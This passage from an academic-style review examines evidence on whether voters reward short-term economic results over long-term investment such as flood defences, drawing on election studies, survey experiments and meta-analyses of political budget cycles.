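The estimate could easily be wrong by 1.5 points in either direction, which is accurate enough to distinguish an effect of 4 points from zero, but not an effect of 1 point. So even if a study finds that early years have "no effect", voters may still give each of them a quarter of the weight they give the election year.

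The results also depend on the model. The American Prospect (2011) described an analysis in which income growth in a president's first year had a strong negative effect on the later vote. Real disposable income per head fell by 3.2 percent in 2009, which under this model added more than 7 points to Barack Obama's expected margin in 2012. Nearly all the supporting analyses used the same 16 elections, from 1948 onwards.

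Forgetting cannot explain a negative effect, because a voter who has forgotten the first year gives it no weight. Perhaps voters like to see a recovery from a bad start. If so, a president would have even more reason to get a recession over with early than in Nordhaus's model. But a researcher with 16 elections can choose among several measures of income and several periods, and some combinations will produce a strong pattern by chance. There is only one new election every four years, so such a pattern can survive for a long time before anyone can test it properly.

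### Deficits and growth in other democracies

Brender and Drazen (2008) got more cases by using more countries. In *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?*, they found that deficits do not help incumbents win re-election in any group of countries. Their 2006 working paper covers 347 campaigns in 74 democracies between 1960 and 2003.

Brender and Drazen used two samples to study whether leaders won another term, regardless of their share of the vote. The narrow sample has 255 campaigns. In nearly all of them, the leader personally sought re-election after at least two fiscal years in office, and about half of these leaders won. The wider sample adds campaigns in which the party ran someone else because the leader had died or reached a term limit. It also counts leaders who quit during the year before the vote as having lost.

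In rich countries and old democracies, voters seemed to punish deficits. If the budget balance improved by 1 percent of GDP in the election year, the leader's chance of re-election rose by 7 to 9 percentage points. The same improvement earlier in the term raised it by 3 to 4.5 points. In poorer countries, election-year deficits made no clear difference.

Brender and Drazen found that in poorer countries and new democracies, an extra percentage point of average annual growth over the term raised a leader's chance of re-election by 7 to 9 percentage points. In rich countries, growth had no detectable effect. Once they accounted for growth over the whole term, growth in the election year had no additional effect, which is evidence that voters in the first group don't forget earlier growth. These voters also seem to have distinguished between sources of growth, since growth due to domestic causes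 helped the leader but growth due to the world economy did not.

The result for deficits is more directly relevant to long-term investment, because Jacobs counts paying down public debt as an example of such investment. Voters in rich countries appear to reward something close to this, even in an election year. But a government can also improve its budget balance by putting off flood defences, and voters are less likely to notice the delay.

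Popular leaders may find it easier to keep budgets tight, in which case popularity would explain both the smaller deficit and the victory. Brender and Drazen controlled for the leader's previous vote or the party's share of seats, and their results held. That is a reasonable check, but a leader's popularity can change a great deal within a term.

By contrast, Klomp and de Haan (2013), in *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, found that governing parties gained a small number of votes where fiscal policy changed before elections. They used data on 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005 and estimated the pre-election change separately for each country. In most countries, fiscal policy hardly changed. Where it did, a pre-election rise in spending added about 2.5 percentage points to a governing party's vote, and a rise in the deficit added about 1.1 points, though the evidence for the deficit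 effect is weaker.

Gootjes, de Haan and Jong-A-Pin, in *Do fiscal rules constrain political budget cycles?*, point out that Brender and Drazen measured support for the prime minister's party, whereas Klomp and de Haan measured support for all the parties in government. This could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In Klomp and de Haan's data, a pre-election rise in spending gained the coalition as a whole about 4.8 points but its largest party only about 1.2. A prime minister might raise spending before an election and see most of the votes it gains go to coalition partners.

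Klomp and de Haan's figures also show little sign that voters give more weight to growth at the end of a term. An extra percentage point of growth in the election year was associated with about 0.13 percentage points more of the vote, and an extra point of average growth over the rest of the term with about 0.48. The rest of a four-year term is three years, so an extra point of growth in any one of those years was associated with about 0.16, slightly more than in the election year.

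### A Swedish tax cut

Studies of whole countries cannot show which voters changed their minds. *Digging into the Pocketbook* (Healy, Persson and Snowberg, 2017) linked a survey of Swedish voters to their tax records. Most research on individual voters relies on people's memory of how their finances have changed, and people who like the government tend to remember an improvement. The tax records gave each household's disposable income for every year of the government's term, from 2006 to 2010.

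Healy and colleagues estimated how each year's change in income affected support for the Alliance, the governing centre-right coalition. Changes in the first year had the largest effect in every version of the analysis, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one.

The American results would suggest the opposite of this, and Swedes are not unusual voters in other respects. When the same researchers asked Swedes to rate graphs of imaginary economies, they gave most weight to the final year, as Americans do. Some psychologists attribute this habit to the end heuristic. In national elections, Swedes also seem to give more weight to the last years of a term, although the results are hard to interpret because terms have differed in length.

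This government's first year was unusual, however, because the Alliance had campaigned on cutting taxes on earnings and did so soon after taking office. The cut went mainly to workers on low and middle incomes, and taxes on pensions and benefits stayed the same. The year that mattered most to voters was therefore also the year in which the government did most to change their incomes, and a single election cannot show whether they were responding to the timing or to the tax cut. The global recession reached Sweden in 2008, and Healy and colleagues conclude that voters rewarded the government for its tax cut without blaming it for the recession.

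Another possibility is that the tax cut went to people who would have voted for the Alliance anyway. Healy and colleagues doubt this, because low- and middle-income workers were not its traditional supporters. When they accounted for how people had voted in 2006, the first-year effect weakened somewhat but did not disappear.

The Swedish voters also did not have to remember much, because a worker whose taxes fell in 2007 was still paying less on polling day in 2010. A voter who compared her current income only with her income when the government took office would give all four years equal weight, because the yearly changes add up to the total. Voters gave the first year extra weight, which suggests they also knew why their incomes had risen then, but a benefit that arrives with every payslip is easy to remember.

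The result is good evidence that voters consider more than the last months of a term. They rewarded a tax cut more than three years after it began, but they had been receiving the money throughout. The result therefore gives governments a reason to cut taxes earlier, but less reason to invest in flood defences.

### How long gratitude lasts after a disaster

Disasters offer another way to measure how quickly credit fades. Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, cites a 2011 study by Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller of how long voter gratitude lasts as evidence that the benefits of handling a disaster well can last for more than one election.

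Taheri Hosseinkhani's results suggest that voters' gratitude lasts for months. The data cover nearly 11,000 candidacies in American mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021. On average, disasters in the year before an election had no clear effect on how incumbents did. But a disaster in the final quarter before the vote raised an incumbent's vote share by 5 to 6 percentage points relative to other candidates, and the chance of winning by 7 to 11 points. Disasters in earlier quarters had no clear effect on vote share.

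The headline figure of more than 6 points is the difference between the effect on incumbents and the effect on other candidates, which was slightly negative. Adding that negative effect to the headline figure leaves incumbents about 4 points better off.

The evidence that the effect fades quickly is also weaker than it first appears. The estimated gain for disasters one quarter earlier was 2 to 4 points, with a margin of error so wide that the two quarters may not differ. A clear effect for the later quarter and an unclear one for the earlier quarter do not establish that voters had forgotten the earlier disasters.

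A more basic problem is that the disaster database often gives only the state, so a flood anywhere in a state counts as a disaster for every city in it. By this measure, roughly three-quarters of the candidacies followed a disaster within the year, and many of those cities must have escaped damage. Taheri Hosseinkhani argues that such errors make the effect look smaller than it is, which is right if the errors are random. The study also doesn't measure what the mayors did, so voters may have rewarded a competent response or rallied behind whoever was in charge. Turnout also fell by 1.4 points on average after a disaster, possibly because the worst-affected residents were unable to vote.

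These results may be consistent with Healy and Malhotra's finding that the timing of relief made little difference. Healy and Malhotra measured money that people received, while Taheri Hosseinkhani measured events that people may only have seen on the news. A household that has rebuilt with a federal grant has a reason to remember the grant longer.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the economy. Suppose a government cuts taxes by 1 percent of GDP in an election year and borrows to cover the cost. Disposable income rises, which wins votes in the American studies. The deficit also rises, which in Brender and Drazen's data lowers a rich-country leader's chance of re-election by 7 to 9 percentage points. GDP may hardly change. The same policy would therefore appear to win or lose votes depending on which measure the researcher chose. Both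 results could be correct if voters like the extra income and dislike the borrowing, and which matters more to them may differ from country to country.

Governments also differ in how much they can affect growth. Brender and Drazen suggest that growth may affect American elections because the United States has a large and relatively closed economy, so voters have more reason to credit the president for it. In a small country that depends on trade, voters learn less about the government from growth than from its taxes. The Swedish results fit this explanation, since voters responded much more to the tax cut than to the recession.

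Even in the United States, voters may consider more than the election year. A 2015 review by Christopher Wlezien, cited by Healy and colleagues, shows that the American data are consistent with voters who give equal weight to the last two years of a term and ignore the first two. A president facing such voters would still have little reason to invest early, but could not rely on a boom in the last six months to make up for a bad third year.

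A larger vote share also doesn't guarantee that a government will survive in office. In 2010 the Swedish Alliance increased its share of the vote but lost its parliamentary majority because of the rise of the anti-immigrant Sweden Democrats.

Re-election is also a less sensitive measure than vote share. If incumbents' winning margins are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding a point to the margin changes the winner in only about 4 elections out of 100. In a sample of 255 campaigns divided into two equal groups, chance alone could produce a difference of 12 percentage points in how often leaders win. Brender and Drazen could therefore have missed a benefit as small as the one Klomp and de Haan found for the largest governing party. They may have missed one in poorer countries, where their estimates for election-year deficits are close to zero, but that does not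 explain why deficits were associated with defeat in rich countries.

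## Experiments and surveys on how voters weigh time

In American counties, the president's party won votes for disaster relief but none for preparedness, and we can't tell why from election returns alone. Voters may prefer money now to benefits later. They may have forgotten what the government did early in the term, or never have heard that it was building flood defences. Or they may have heard about the defences and doubted that anyone would finish them. Each of these would produce the same votes, but they call for different remedies. Experiments can separate them by changing one thing at a time, for instance by telling half the respondents that a reform will bring benefits in five years and the other half that it will take forty.

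### Judging a term by its end

Healy and Lenz (*Substituting the End for the Whole*, 2014) asked Americans how they judged a president's economic record. Respondents said they gave all four years of a term roughly equal weight, with only a little extra for the most recent, but Americans don't seem to vote this way.

Healy and Lenz then showed participants graphs of the economy in each year of a presidential term, without saying whose term it was, and asked them to rate the economy under that president. In one comparison, participants rated the economy in Bill Clinton's first term much more highly than the economy in Jimmy Carter's term, although Carter's term had more total growth and higher incomes throughout.

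For example, suppose incomes grow by 4, 4, 3 and 1 percent in the four years of one term, and by 1, 2, 2 and 4 percent in another. Total growth is 12.5 percent in the first term and 9.3 percent in the second. If both terms start from the same income level, incomes are higher in every year of the first term than in the same year of the second. Someone who looks only at growth in the election year will prefer the second term, because incomes grew by 4 percent that year, compared with 1 percent in the first term.

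Forgetting cannot explain the ratings, because participants had all four years in front of them. Nordhaus's model, which relies on forgetting, may therefore describe how people vote but be wrong about why. If so, a better memory would not change how they vote.

After more than two dozen such studies, Healy and Lenz concluded that voters use an end heuristic. They want to judge the whole term, but overall performance is hard to work out, so they judge the end of the term instead without realizing it. Lenz wrote for YouGov that government agencies and the media rarely report how much incomes have grown over a whole term, and voters don't keep track. People also judge other experiences by how they end. For example, patients remember a colonoscopy as less painful if the doctor adds a period of mild pain at the end.

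If this explanation is right, showing people total growth should change their judgement. When Healy and Lenz did this, participants no longer gave extra weight to the election year. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply care more about recent growth, since anyone who did could have ignored the total. Participants may have just used whichever number the researchers made most prominent. But people had also said they wanted to use the total, which makes Healy and Lenz's reading more likely.

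Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, recommends that governments and the media report total growth over a president's term alongside the yearly figures. Governments would then gain less from timing a boom for the election year. The change would do little to encourage investment in flood defences, because total growth up to polling day leaves out benefits that come later.

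In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012) ran games in which participants' pay depended on how well an incumbent performed. Participants still gave too much weight to recent performance, even though they had money at stake and the games had no parties or news coverage. Wanting to judge well was therefore not enough to prevent this bias, but having someone else do the arithmetic helped in Healy and Lenz's experiments.

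### Impatience or distrust

These experiments are about how people judge the past. A voter deciding whether to pay for flood defences has to judge a promise about the future, and may reject it because she doesn't want to wait or because she doesn't believe it.

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tried to separate these reasons in a 2008 survey experiment. They told Americans that Social Security, the public pension system, would run short of money, forcing large tax increases and benefit cuts. They described a reform that could prevent this by raising taxes modestly and trimming benefits now. It resembled the American reforms of 1977 and 1983. Some respondents read that, without the reform, the crisis would come in five years, and others read that it would come in forty.

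Support was nearly 20 percent higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was forty years away. This could reflect either impatience or doubt that the reform would be carried out as promised. But when Jacobs and Matthews assured some respondents that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" and easy to carry out, the timing made significantly less difference. Timing also mattered only to respondents with little trust in government. Those who trusted politicians to keep their promises supported both versions about equally.

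Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people opposed the slower reform because they placed less value on the future or expected to die before it paid off. The delay reduced support more when they described the benefits only in words than when they gave dollar amounts, which is what one would expect if people were unsure what they would get.

The forty-year version also required people to pay for much longer, because the costs continued until the benefits began. At the 2.9 percent annual interest rate the Social Security Administration assumed, its yearly benefit would have to be about 17 times as large as the other version's to be equally good value. Some of the lost support may therefore have come from people who noticed that the forty-year version was a worse deal.

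This weakens the 20 percent figure as a measure of how much people discount the future, but it doesn't explain the result for trust. A longer series of payments should have put off trusting respondents too. They don't seem to have missed the difference by reading less carefully, because Jacobs and Matthews found that trust had no significant effect on how long people spent reading or on what they understood about the timing. However, the researchers could not assign trust at random, so people who trust the government may also differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

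Jacobs and Matthews's later experiments varied who would carry out the policy. In *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015), they describe a proposal to raise the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would. Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local governments doubled support. Impatience cannot explain the difference, because the roads and the tax were the same in each case.

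They also tested rules meant to reassure people. Support rose when the money would go into a trust fund, a separate account reserved for one purpose, whether it was for environmental protection or border control. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to raise support. Taking long-term spending out of politicians' hands may therefore not make people much more willing to pay for it, even though such officials might spend the money better.

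Research in other countries also suggests that people prefer earlier benefits but will wait for larger ones. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* (Christensen and Rapeli, 2021) found only a slight preference for quick rewards in Finland. *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) showed 2,405 people in Britain pairs of policies for saving lives and asked them to choose one from each pair. The policies differed at random in cost, policy area, number of lives saved and how long the benefits would take to arrive.

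Barnfield tested whether people especially value benefits that arrive while they are still alive. Respondents aged 55 and over were about 10 percentage points less likely to choose a policy when its benefits were delayed by 30 years instead of 10, and another 9 points less likely when the delay was 50 years instead of 30. On Barnfield's assumptions about life expectancy, the first change moves the benefits from within these respondents' lifetimes to after their deaths, while in the second the benefits arrive after their deaths either way. The two changes had almost the same effect, so the preference for earlier benefits doesn't look selfish. Barnfield thinks uncertainty may explain it, but the experiment did not measure how much respondents believed in the promised benefits.

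The number of lives saved mattered more to respondents than the delay. They much preferred a policy that saved 100,000 lives in the distant future to one that saved 500 within their lifetimes. But the gap in lives saved was so large that even someone who valued lives 5 percent less for every year of delay would choose 100,000 lives in a century over 500 today. The result shows that people will wait for a large enough benefit, but not that they will wait for the kind of return a flood defence offers.

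### Dividing money between relief and preparedness

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3 percent of the total. If the survey answers reflect what people want, the government spent far less on preparedness than the public would have chosen.

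A near-even split might also mean that people had no strong view, since many would set two sliding bars near the middle if they had no information about what either kind of spending achieves. Even a perfectly far-sighted person might still spend some money on relief, because some disasters will happen anyway and their victims will need help. The answers are good evidence that people don't care only about relief, but poor evidence of exactly how much preparedness they want.

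Bechtel and Mannino tested whether people underrate preparedness because they don't know how well it works. They told a random third of respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than the group not told this, which allocated $44 million on average. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats, but small relative to the saving described, so ignorance of the benefits can be only part of the explanation.

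Respondents also considered a local dam that would reduce future flood damage by about $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. Bechtel and Mannino randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, and asked how people would vote in a referendum. On a scale where 100 is the strongest support, average support was about 63 at the highest price and 68 at the lowest. Even at $2 million, a tenth of what the dam would save, more than 30 percent of respondents opposed it or were indifferent.

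Unlike Jacobs and Matthews, Bechtel and Mannino found some evidence of impatience. The most patient third of respondents gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient third, and their support for the dam was 6 or 7 points higher. Trust in politicians made no clear difference. However, the survey's measure may not capture patience alone. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard questions about patience tend to mix attitudes to time with attitudes to risk.

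The designs may also explain why trust mattered in one study and not in the other. Someone who thinks the government will waste money on preparedness may expect it to waste relief money too, so her distrust gives her no reason to favour either. The dam question stated the reduction in damage as a fact and put the local government in charge, so respondents had less to distrust. Jacobs and Matthews asked about a promise that national politicians would have to keep for decades, as a real flood-defence programme might require.

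### Support for prevention and the vote

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that researchers have wrongly blamed voters for the neglect of prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. Neither sample was random, but they weighted the answers to make each sample resemble the population. They told respondents how prevention differs from relief and that higher spending might require higher taxes.

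Sixty-nine percent of respondents said the government should put prevention first, while 20 percent chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as the pandemic became less prominent, but people still clearly put prevention first.

Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that people supported disaster prevention only because it sounded sensible, without having thought about it before. They asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending before the survey mentioned prevention or relief. About 30 percent brought up prevention and 33 percent relief. They also gave respondents nine reasons to put prevention first and ten to put relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who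 had read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among people who had also read the reasons for relief. For putting relief first, the figures were 0.61 and 0.55. Counterarguments weakened both views by a similar amount, which suggests that support for prevention is at least as firm as support for relief.

For the question of elections, their most relevant test concerned an imaginary governor running for re-election. Respondents said how likely they were to vote for a governor who had increased spending on prevention, one who had not, one who had increased spending on relief, and one who had not. In both cases the governor who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Gilens and colleagues estimated

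likelihood of voting for the governor = a + b₁ × voted for them before + b₂ × prevention + b₃ × increase + b₄ × (prevention × increase)

Each variable is one if the description applies and zero otherwise. The reward for increasing relief spending is therefore b₃, and the reward for increasing prevention spending is b₃ + b₄, which was 3.3 times as large. Increasing prevention spending raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for increasing relief spending.

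Healy and Malhotra found the reverse in real elections. One reason may be that respondents learned exactly what the governor had done, whereas real voters may never hear about prevention spending. The experiment also removed much of what makes relief popular, since the governor spent more on relief in general and respondents neither saw news of a flooded town nor expected a cheque themselves. Real voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals, so a fairer comparison would include a governor who had just sent money to people whose homes had flooded.

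Survey respondents also don't have to weigh the other issues in a real election. Gilens and colleagues included only whether the respondent had voted for the governor before, as a proxy for everything else that affects a vote.

They checked the surveys against real votes by finding every state ballot measure devoted solely to preparing for natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. There were 12, including 11 referendums that legislatures had put on general-election ballots. Voters approved 82 percent of these 11, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums in a similar period. The difference means little with so few cases, since one more defeat would have reduced the figure to 73 percent. Only one of the 12 measures, California's 2006 flood-control measure, had a statewide poll to compare with the result. Its share of the vote was about 5 points above its 59.6 percent support in the last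 poll, excluding undecided respondents.

These results show that people will vote for prevention when it is the only thing on the ballot, but not that they will vote for a politician who provides it. Legislatures also choose when to hold a referendum, and some held theirs soon after a disaster. Several of the measures, including those in California, Oregon and Pennsylvania, raised the money through bonds, which spread the cost over later years, so voters who approved them were not accepting the early cost that makes long-term investment politically difficult.

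Gilens and colleagues make a convincing case that most Americans want more disaster prevention, but a weaker case that politicians would gain votes by providing it. Short, one of the researchers, is more optimistic. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has bipartisan support and comes with an explanation of the losses it would prevent. The governor experiment did not vary any of these conditions, so it cannot show how much each matters.

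### What legislators believe

If the public wants prevention, politicians may not know it. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, but legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. According to the 2035 Initiative, legislators respond to what they think voters want, although they remain more willing to spend on relief. Similarly, in the Canadian survey, local politicians who thought voters were short-sighted were less likely to choose the longer-lasting bridge.

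As part of the study, Anderson and colleagues told members of the public how much their state spent on disaster preparedness and relief, how this compared with the national average and how much damage past disasters had done. On average, respondents wanted about six times the current spending on each. That shows strong support for preparedness, but multiplying both by six would leave the balance between them unchanged, so the answers give little guidance on priorities to a legislature that cannot afford both increases.

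Legislators may also be less mistaken than they seem. A legislator who says constituents care more about relief may be thinking of who phones the office, who turns up at meetings and what wins votes. Relief gives large benefits to people who know they need them, whereas prevention spreads its benefits across many people who may never learn they were at risk. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials may respond more to small, vocal groups than to their constituents as a whole. In that case, showing legislators a poll would correct their view of public opinion but give them little reason to change the budget.

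### Information and credit

Voters may prefer prevention and still reward relief if they hear much more about relief. Suppose, using the experiment's figures, that 9.9 percent of voters who learn about a governor's prevention spending switch to that governor, compared with 1.5 percent of those who learn about relief spending. If one voter in twenty hears about the prevention and half hear about the relief, prevention gains the governor about 0.5 percentage points and relief gains 0.75. A governor who wanted only to win would choose relief, even though voters who knew about both would prefer prevention.

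Nobody has measured those shares, but news coverage of disasters tends to focus on their immediate effects. Coverage may influence officials too. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment by Mullin and Hansen, who told randomly selected local officials that a newspaper had reported on flooding caused by failed infrastructure. These officials became more willing to support repairs that would require a substantial tax increase.

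Some evidence counts against this explanation. Healy and Malhotra found that even the largest preparedness projects won no extra credit from voters, and Bechtel and Mannino's respondents changed their answers only slightly when they learned how much damage preparation could prevent.

Even so, people in the experiments seem willing to pay for later benefits when they know about them and believe they will arrive, which gives little support to the view that voters don't care about the future. A government that builds flood defences must persuade voters who distrust it to give it credit years before anyone can see whether the defences work.

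## Government accounts and project records before elections

An incumbent who expects voters to reward quick results can try to speed up the whole economy before an election, or can change the government's own taxes and spending. Economists have mostly failed to find election-year booms. They have found election-year swings in budgets, though these are smaller than many individual studies report. Budget totals show little about whether governments give up investments such as flood defences to pay for these swings.

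### Growth and unemployment

The usual test asks whether the economy does better before an election than its recent past would lead one to expect. Drazen describes an equation of this kind:

growth = a × earlier growth + b × other conditions + d × election + error

The other conditions might include growth in the rest of the world. The election variable equals one in the quarter of the vote and the quarters just before it, a span of one to two years, and zero otherwise. If governments create booms before elections, d should be positive.

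In 1997, Alberto Alesina, Nouriel Roubini and Gerald Cohen reported that they had run this test on 18 rich countries from 1960 to 1993 and rejected the idea of a pre-election boom. Researchers had been failing to find one in the United States since 1978, and later work with more sophisticated methods did not find one either.

American economic growth follows a pattern within presidential terms that depends on the president's party. Between 1949 and 1994, growth under Democratic presidents rose from about 3 percent a year soon after they took office to about 6 percent in their second year, and then slowed. Under Republicans it fell from the same starting level to zero and then recovered. By the fourth year, growth was the same under both parties. Only the Republican terms resembled the cycle Nordhaus predicted, while the Democratic terms showed the reverse. This looks more like a partisan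 cycle than an opportunistic one, although economists disagree about the cause.

Inflation and the money supply fit Nordhaus's prediction better. In many rich countries, inflation rose after elections, and the money supply grew faster in the year or so before them. In the United States, both patterns appear only before about 1980. Drazen thinks government budgets could explain the growth in money. If a government spends more before an election, interest rates tend to rise, and a central bank that wants to stay out of politics may supply extra money to keep them steady. The money supply then grows faster before elections even though nobody at the bank is trying to help the incumbent. In support of this, the American money supply followed the election calendar in the 1960s and 1970s, but the interest rate the Federal Reserve controls did not.

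One reason governments that want votes might not create booms is that they can't time them, an explanation Drazen takes from Michael Lewis-Beck. A stimulus that arrives six months late helps whoever won the election. Another possible reason is that they don't need a boom to win votes. If a government sends one household in ten a payment worth 2 percent of its income, those households will notice, but the payments add up to only about 0.2 percent of national income. No one could detect that in growth figures that move by a couple of points from year to year for other reasons, so researchers have to look for this kind of spending in the budget itself.

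### Combining the budget studies

Researchers have published enough studies of election-year budgets to allow meta-analysis, which treats each published estimate as one observation and analyses them all together. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, collected 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015.

The original studies used different units, so Philips converted each estimate into a partial correlation:

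r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations. The value of r lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as t. It measures how closely the budget follows the election calendar after the study accounts for its other variables.

| Budget measure | Number of estimates | Average partial correlation with elections |
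|---|---|---|
| Spending | 699 | 0.05 |
| Revenue | 243 | −0.05 |
| Budget balance | 234 | −0.11 |
| Debt | 22 | 0.01 |

In election years, spending tends to rise, revenue tends to fall and the budget balance tends to get worse. When Philips gave more weight to estimates based on more observations, the estimate for debt rose to about 0.05, and the effects on spending, revenue, the budget balance and debt were all statistically significant.

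A correlation below 0.10 is small by the usual convention. Squaring the partial correlation between elections and the budget balance gives about 0.01, so elections explain roughly 1 percent of the variation that the studies' other variables leave unexplained. But a small correlation can still correspond to a large amount of money. Suppose one year in four has an election, and budget balances vary by about 3 percent of GDP for unrelated reasons such as recessions. If elections worsen the balance by an average of 0.6 percent of GDP, which a finance minister would consider a great deal of money, the partial correlation is only about 0.09.

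Philips's average also depends on whether the original studies accounted for the fact that most of each year's budget repeats the previous year's. Among studies of the budget balance, accounting for this weakened the estimated effect of elections by about 0.19, which is large compared with the average of −0.11. Philips concludes that studies that don't account for it overstate the cycle.

Publication bias is a more general problem. Journals are more likely to publish clear results, and researchers who run an analysis in several ways may report only the version that gives one. Suppose twenty teams look for a cycle that does not exist. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one will find a "significant" effect by chance. If only that team publishes, all the published evidence will support the cycle.

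Cazals and Mandon (2016), in *Political Budget Cycles*, looked for signs of this in 1,726 regressions from 57 papers, of which 1,331 gave enough information to use. First, the t values bunch around 2, which is about the level a result needs to count as statistically significant. Nothing about governments would produce a cluster there. Second, the less precise studies report larger effects. To measure this, Cazals and Mandon estimated

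reported effect = β₀ + β₁ × standard error + error

Without publication bias, small studies would overestimate and underestimate the effect equally, and β₁ would be about zero. If researchers need a t value of at least 2 to publish, they can publish a small study with a large standard error only if it finds a large effect, so β₁ is positive. β₀ is the effect that an extremely precise study would report, and it is used as an estimate of the true effect.

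Cazals and Mandon estimate that β₁ is between 0.64 and 0.92 and β₀ is between 0.02 and 0.03. If β₁ is 0.8 and β₀ is 0.03, a study with 400 observations and a standard error of about 0.05 will on average report an effect of 0.07, more than half of which is bias. A study with 10,000 observations will on average report an effect of 0.04.

Small studies may also report larger effects because some of them cover countries that have recently become democratic. These countries have had few elections, so estimates for them are imprecise, and their cycles may really be larger. That would make β₁ positive even without selective reporting. It would not explain why so many t values fall near 2, however, so selective reporting very probably exaggerates the reported effects to some extent.

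The working paper concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, but less than the literature suggests. When Cazals and Mandon analysed spending and revenue separately, they found no strong evidence of manipulation in either, and only the effect on the budget balance held up. The published version, *Political Budget Cycles* (Mandon and Cazals, 2019), uses 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and finds "little, if any, systematic evidence" that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. The effect shrank from small to almost nothing between two versions of the same project, so it is too fragile to rely on heavily.

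Philips also found publication bias but still found a cycle after correcting for it. The results may differ because the two analyses covered different elections. Cazals and Mandon included only studies that compared national budgets across two or more countries. In Philips's collection, nearly half of the estimates come from single-country studies, and more than a third concern municipal or state elections, where Philips found somewhat stronger spending cycles than at the national level. Both findings could be right if the typical national government changes its budget very little before elections and some local governments change theirs more.

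The average effect reported in studies fell by more than half between 1992 and 2014. Governments may have become more restrained, but Mandon and Cazals found that selective reporting by researchers had declined over the previous 25 years, which explains at least part of the fall.

### Where the swings are larger

Brender and Drazen argued in *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies* (2005) that the small average comes from a few countries with large swings and many with none, rather than from small swings in many countries. They found a deficit cycle across a large group of countries, but it disappeared once they removed the new democracies. On this account, voters who have seen few elections are easier to impress with a burst of spending, and they learn to distrust it with experience.

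Min Shi and Jakob Svensson (2006) put more emphasis on how informed voters are than on how long they have been voting. In their model, a government can borrow to pay for something popular. Voters who follow the public finances notice the borrowing, while those who don't conclude that the government is good at its job. Governments borrow more before a vote when more voters are uninformed and when politicians gain more personally from office. Shi and Svensson found that, across 85 countries between 1975 and 1995, deficits rose by almost 1 percent of GDP in election years, with larger swings in developing countries.

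The most detailed recent evidence on poorer countries comes from de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023), in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*. They studied up to 104 countries from 1993 to 2022. Budgets cover whole years, while elections can fall in any month, so they divided each election between two years. An election in month M counts as M/12 in its own year and (12 − M)/12 in the year before. A vote in March therefore counts mostly towards the previous year, when most of the campaign spending would have happened. They then estimated

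budget this year = β₀ × budget last year + β₁ × election + controls + country effect + year effect

The controls include income, growth, inflation and public debt. Elections raised the primary deficit, which leaves out interest payments, by 0.6 percent of GDP. Spending rose by 0.5 percent of GDP, from an average of 23 percent, and revenue from indirect taxes such as sales taxes fell by 0.3 percent. The government wage bill rose by 0.1 percent of GDP. Most of the loosening happened in the twelve months before the vote.

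A popular government that can choose its election date may call an early vote and have no need to spend beforehand, which would make cycles look smaller in these figures than they are. De Haan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only elections held on schedule, in the 85 countries for which they had the dates. The results for the deficit, spending and indirect taxes hardly changed. The rise in the wage bill was no longer statistically significant, but this seems to be because the sample had fewer countries.

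Their findings don't support Brender and Drazen's explanation. Among the democracies in their sample, the first four elections after a country became democratic did not differ in effect from later ones. The difference may have existed in earlier decades and since faded. Dividing the sample also leaves fewer elections in each group, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The evidence on voter information is clearer. De Haan and colleagues measured voter information by multiplying secondary-school attainment by press freedom, and found that elections had no significant effect on deficits where voters were well informed. Cycles were also weaker under strong fiscal rules.

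It is not settled whether poor countries generally have larger cycles than rich ones, though many studies have found that they do. Philips lists development and democracy among the conditions that matter, but the analysis offers little evidence for this. Accounting for national income made no clear difference to a study's estimate. Only about 1 percent of the estimates came from studies that accounted for democracy, and in Philips's preferred models these estimates did not differ reliably from the rest. According to de Haan and colleagues, Mandon and Cazals found no difference by level of development after correcting for publication bias.

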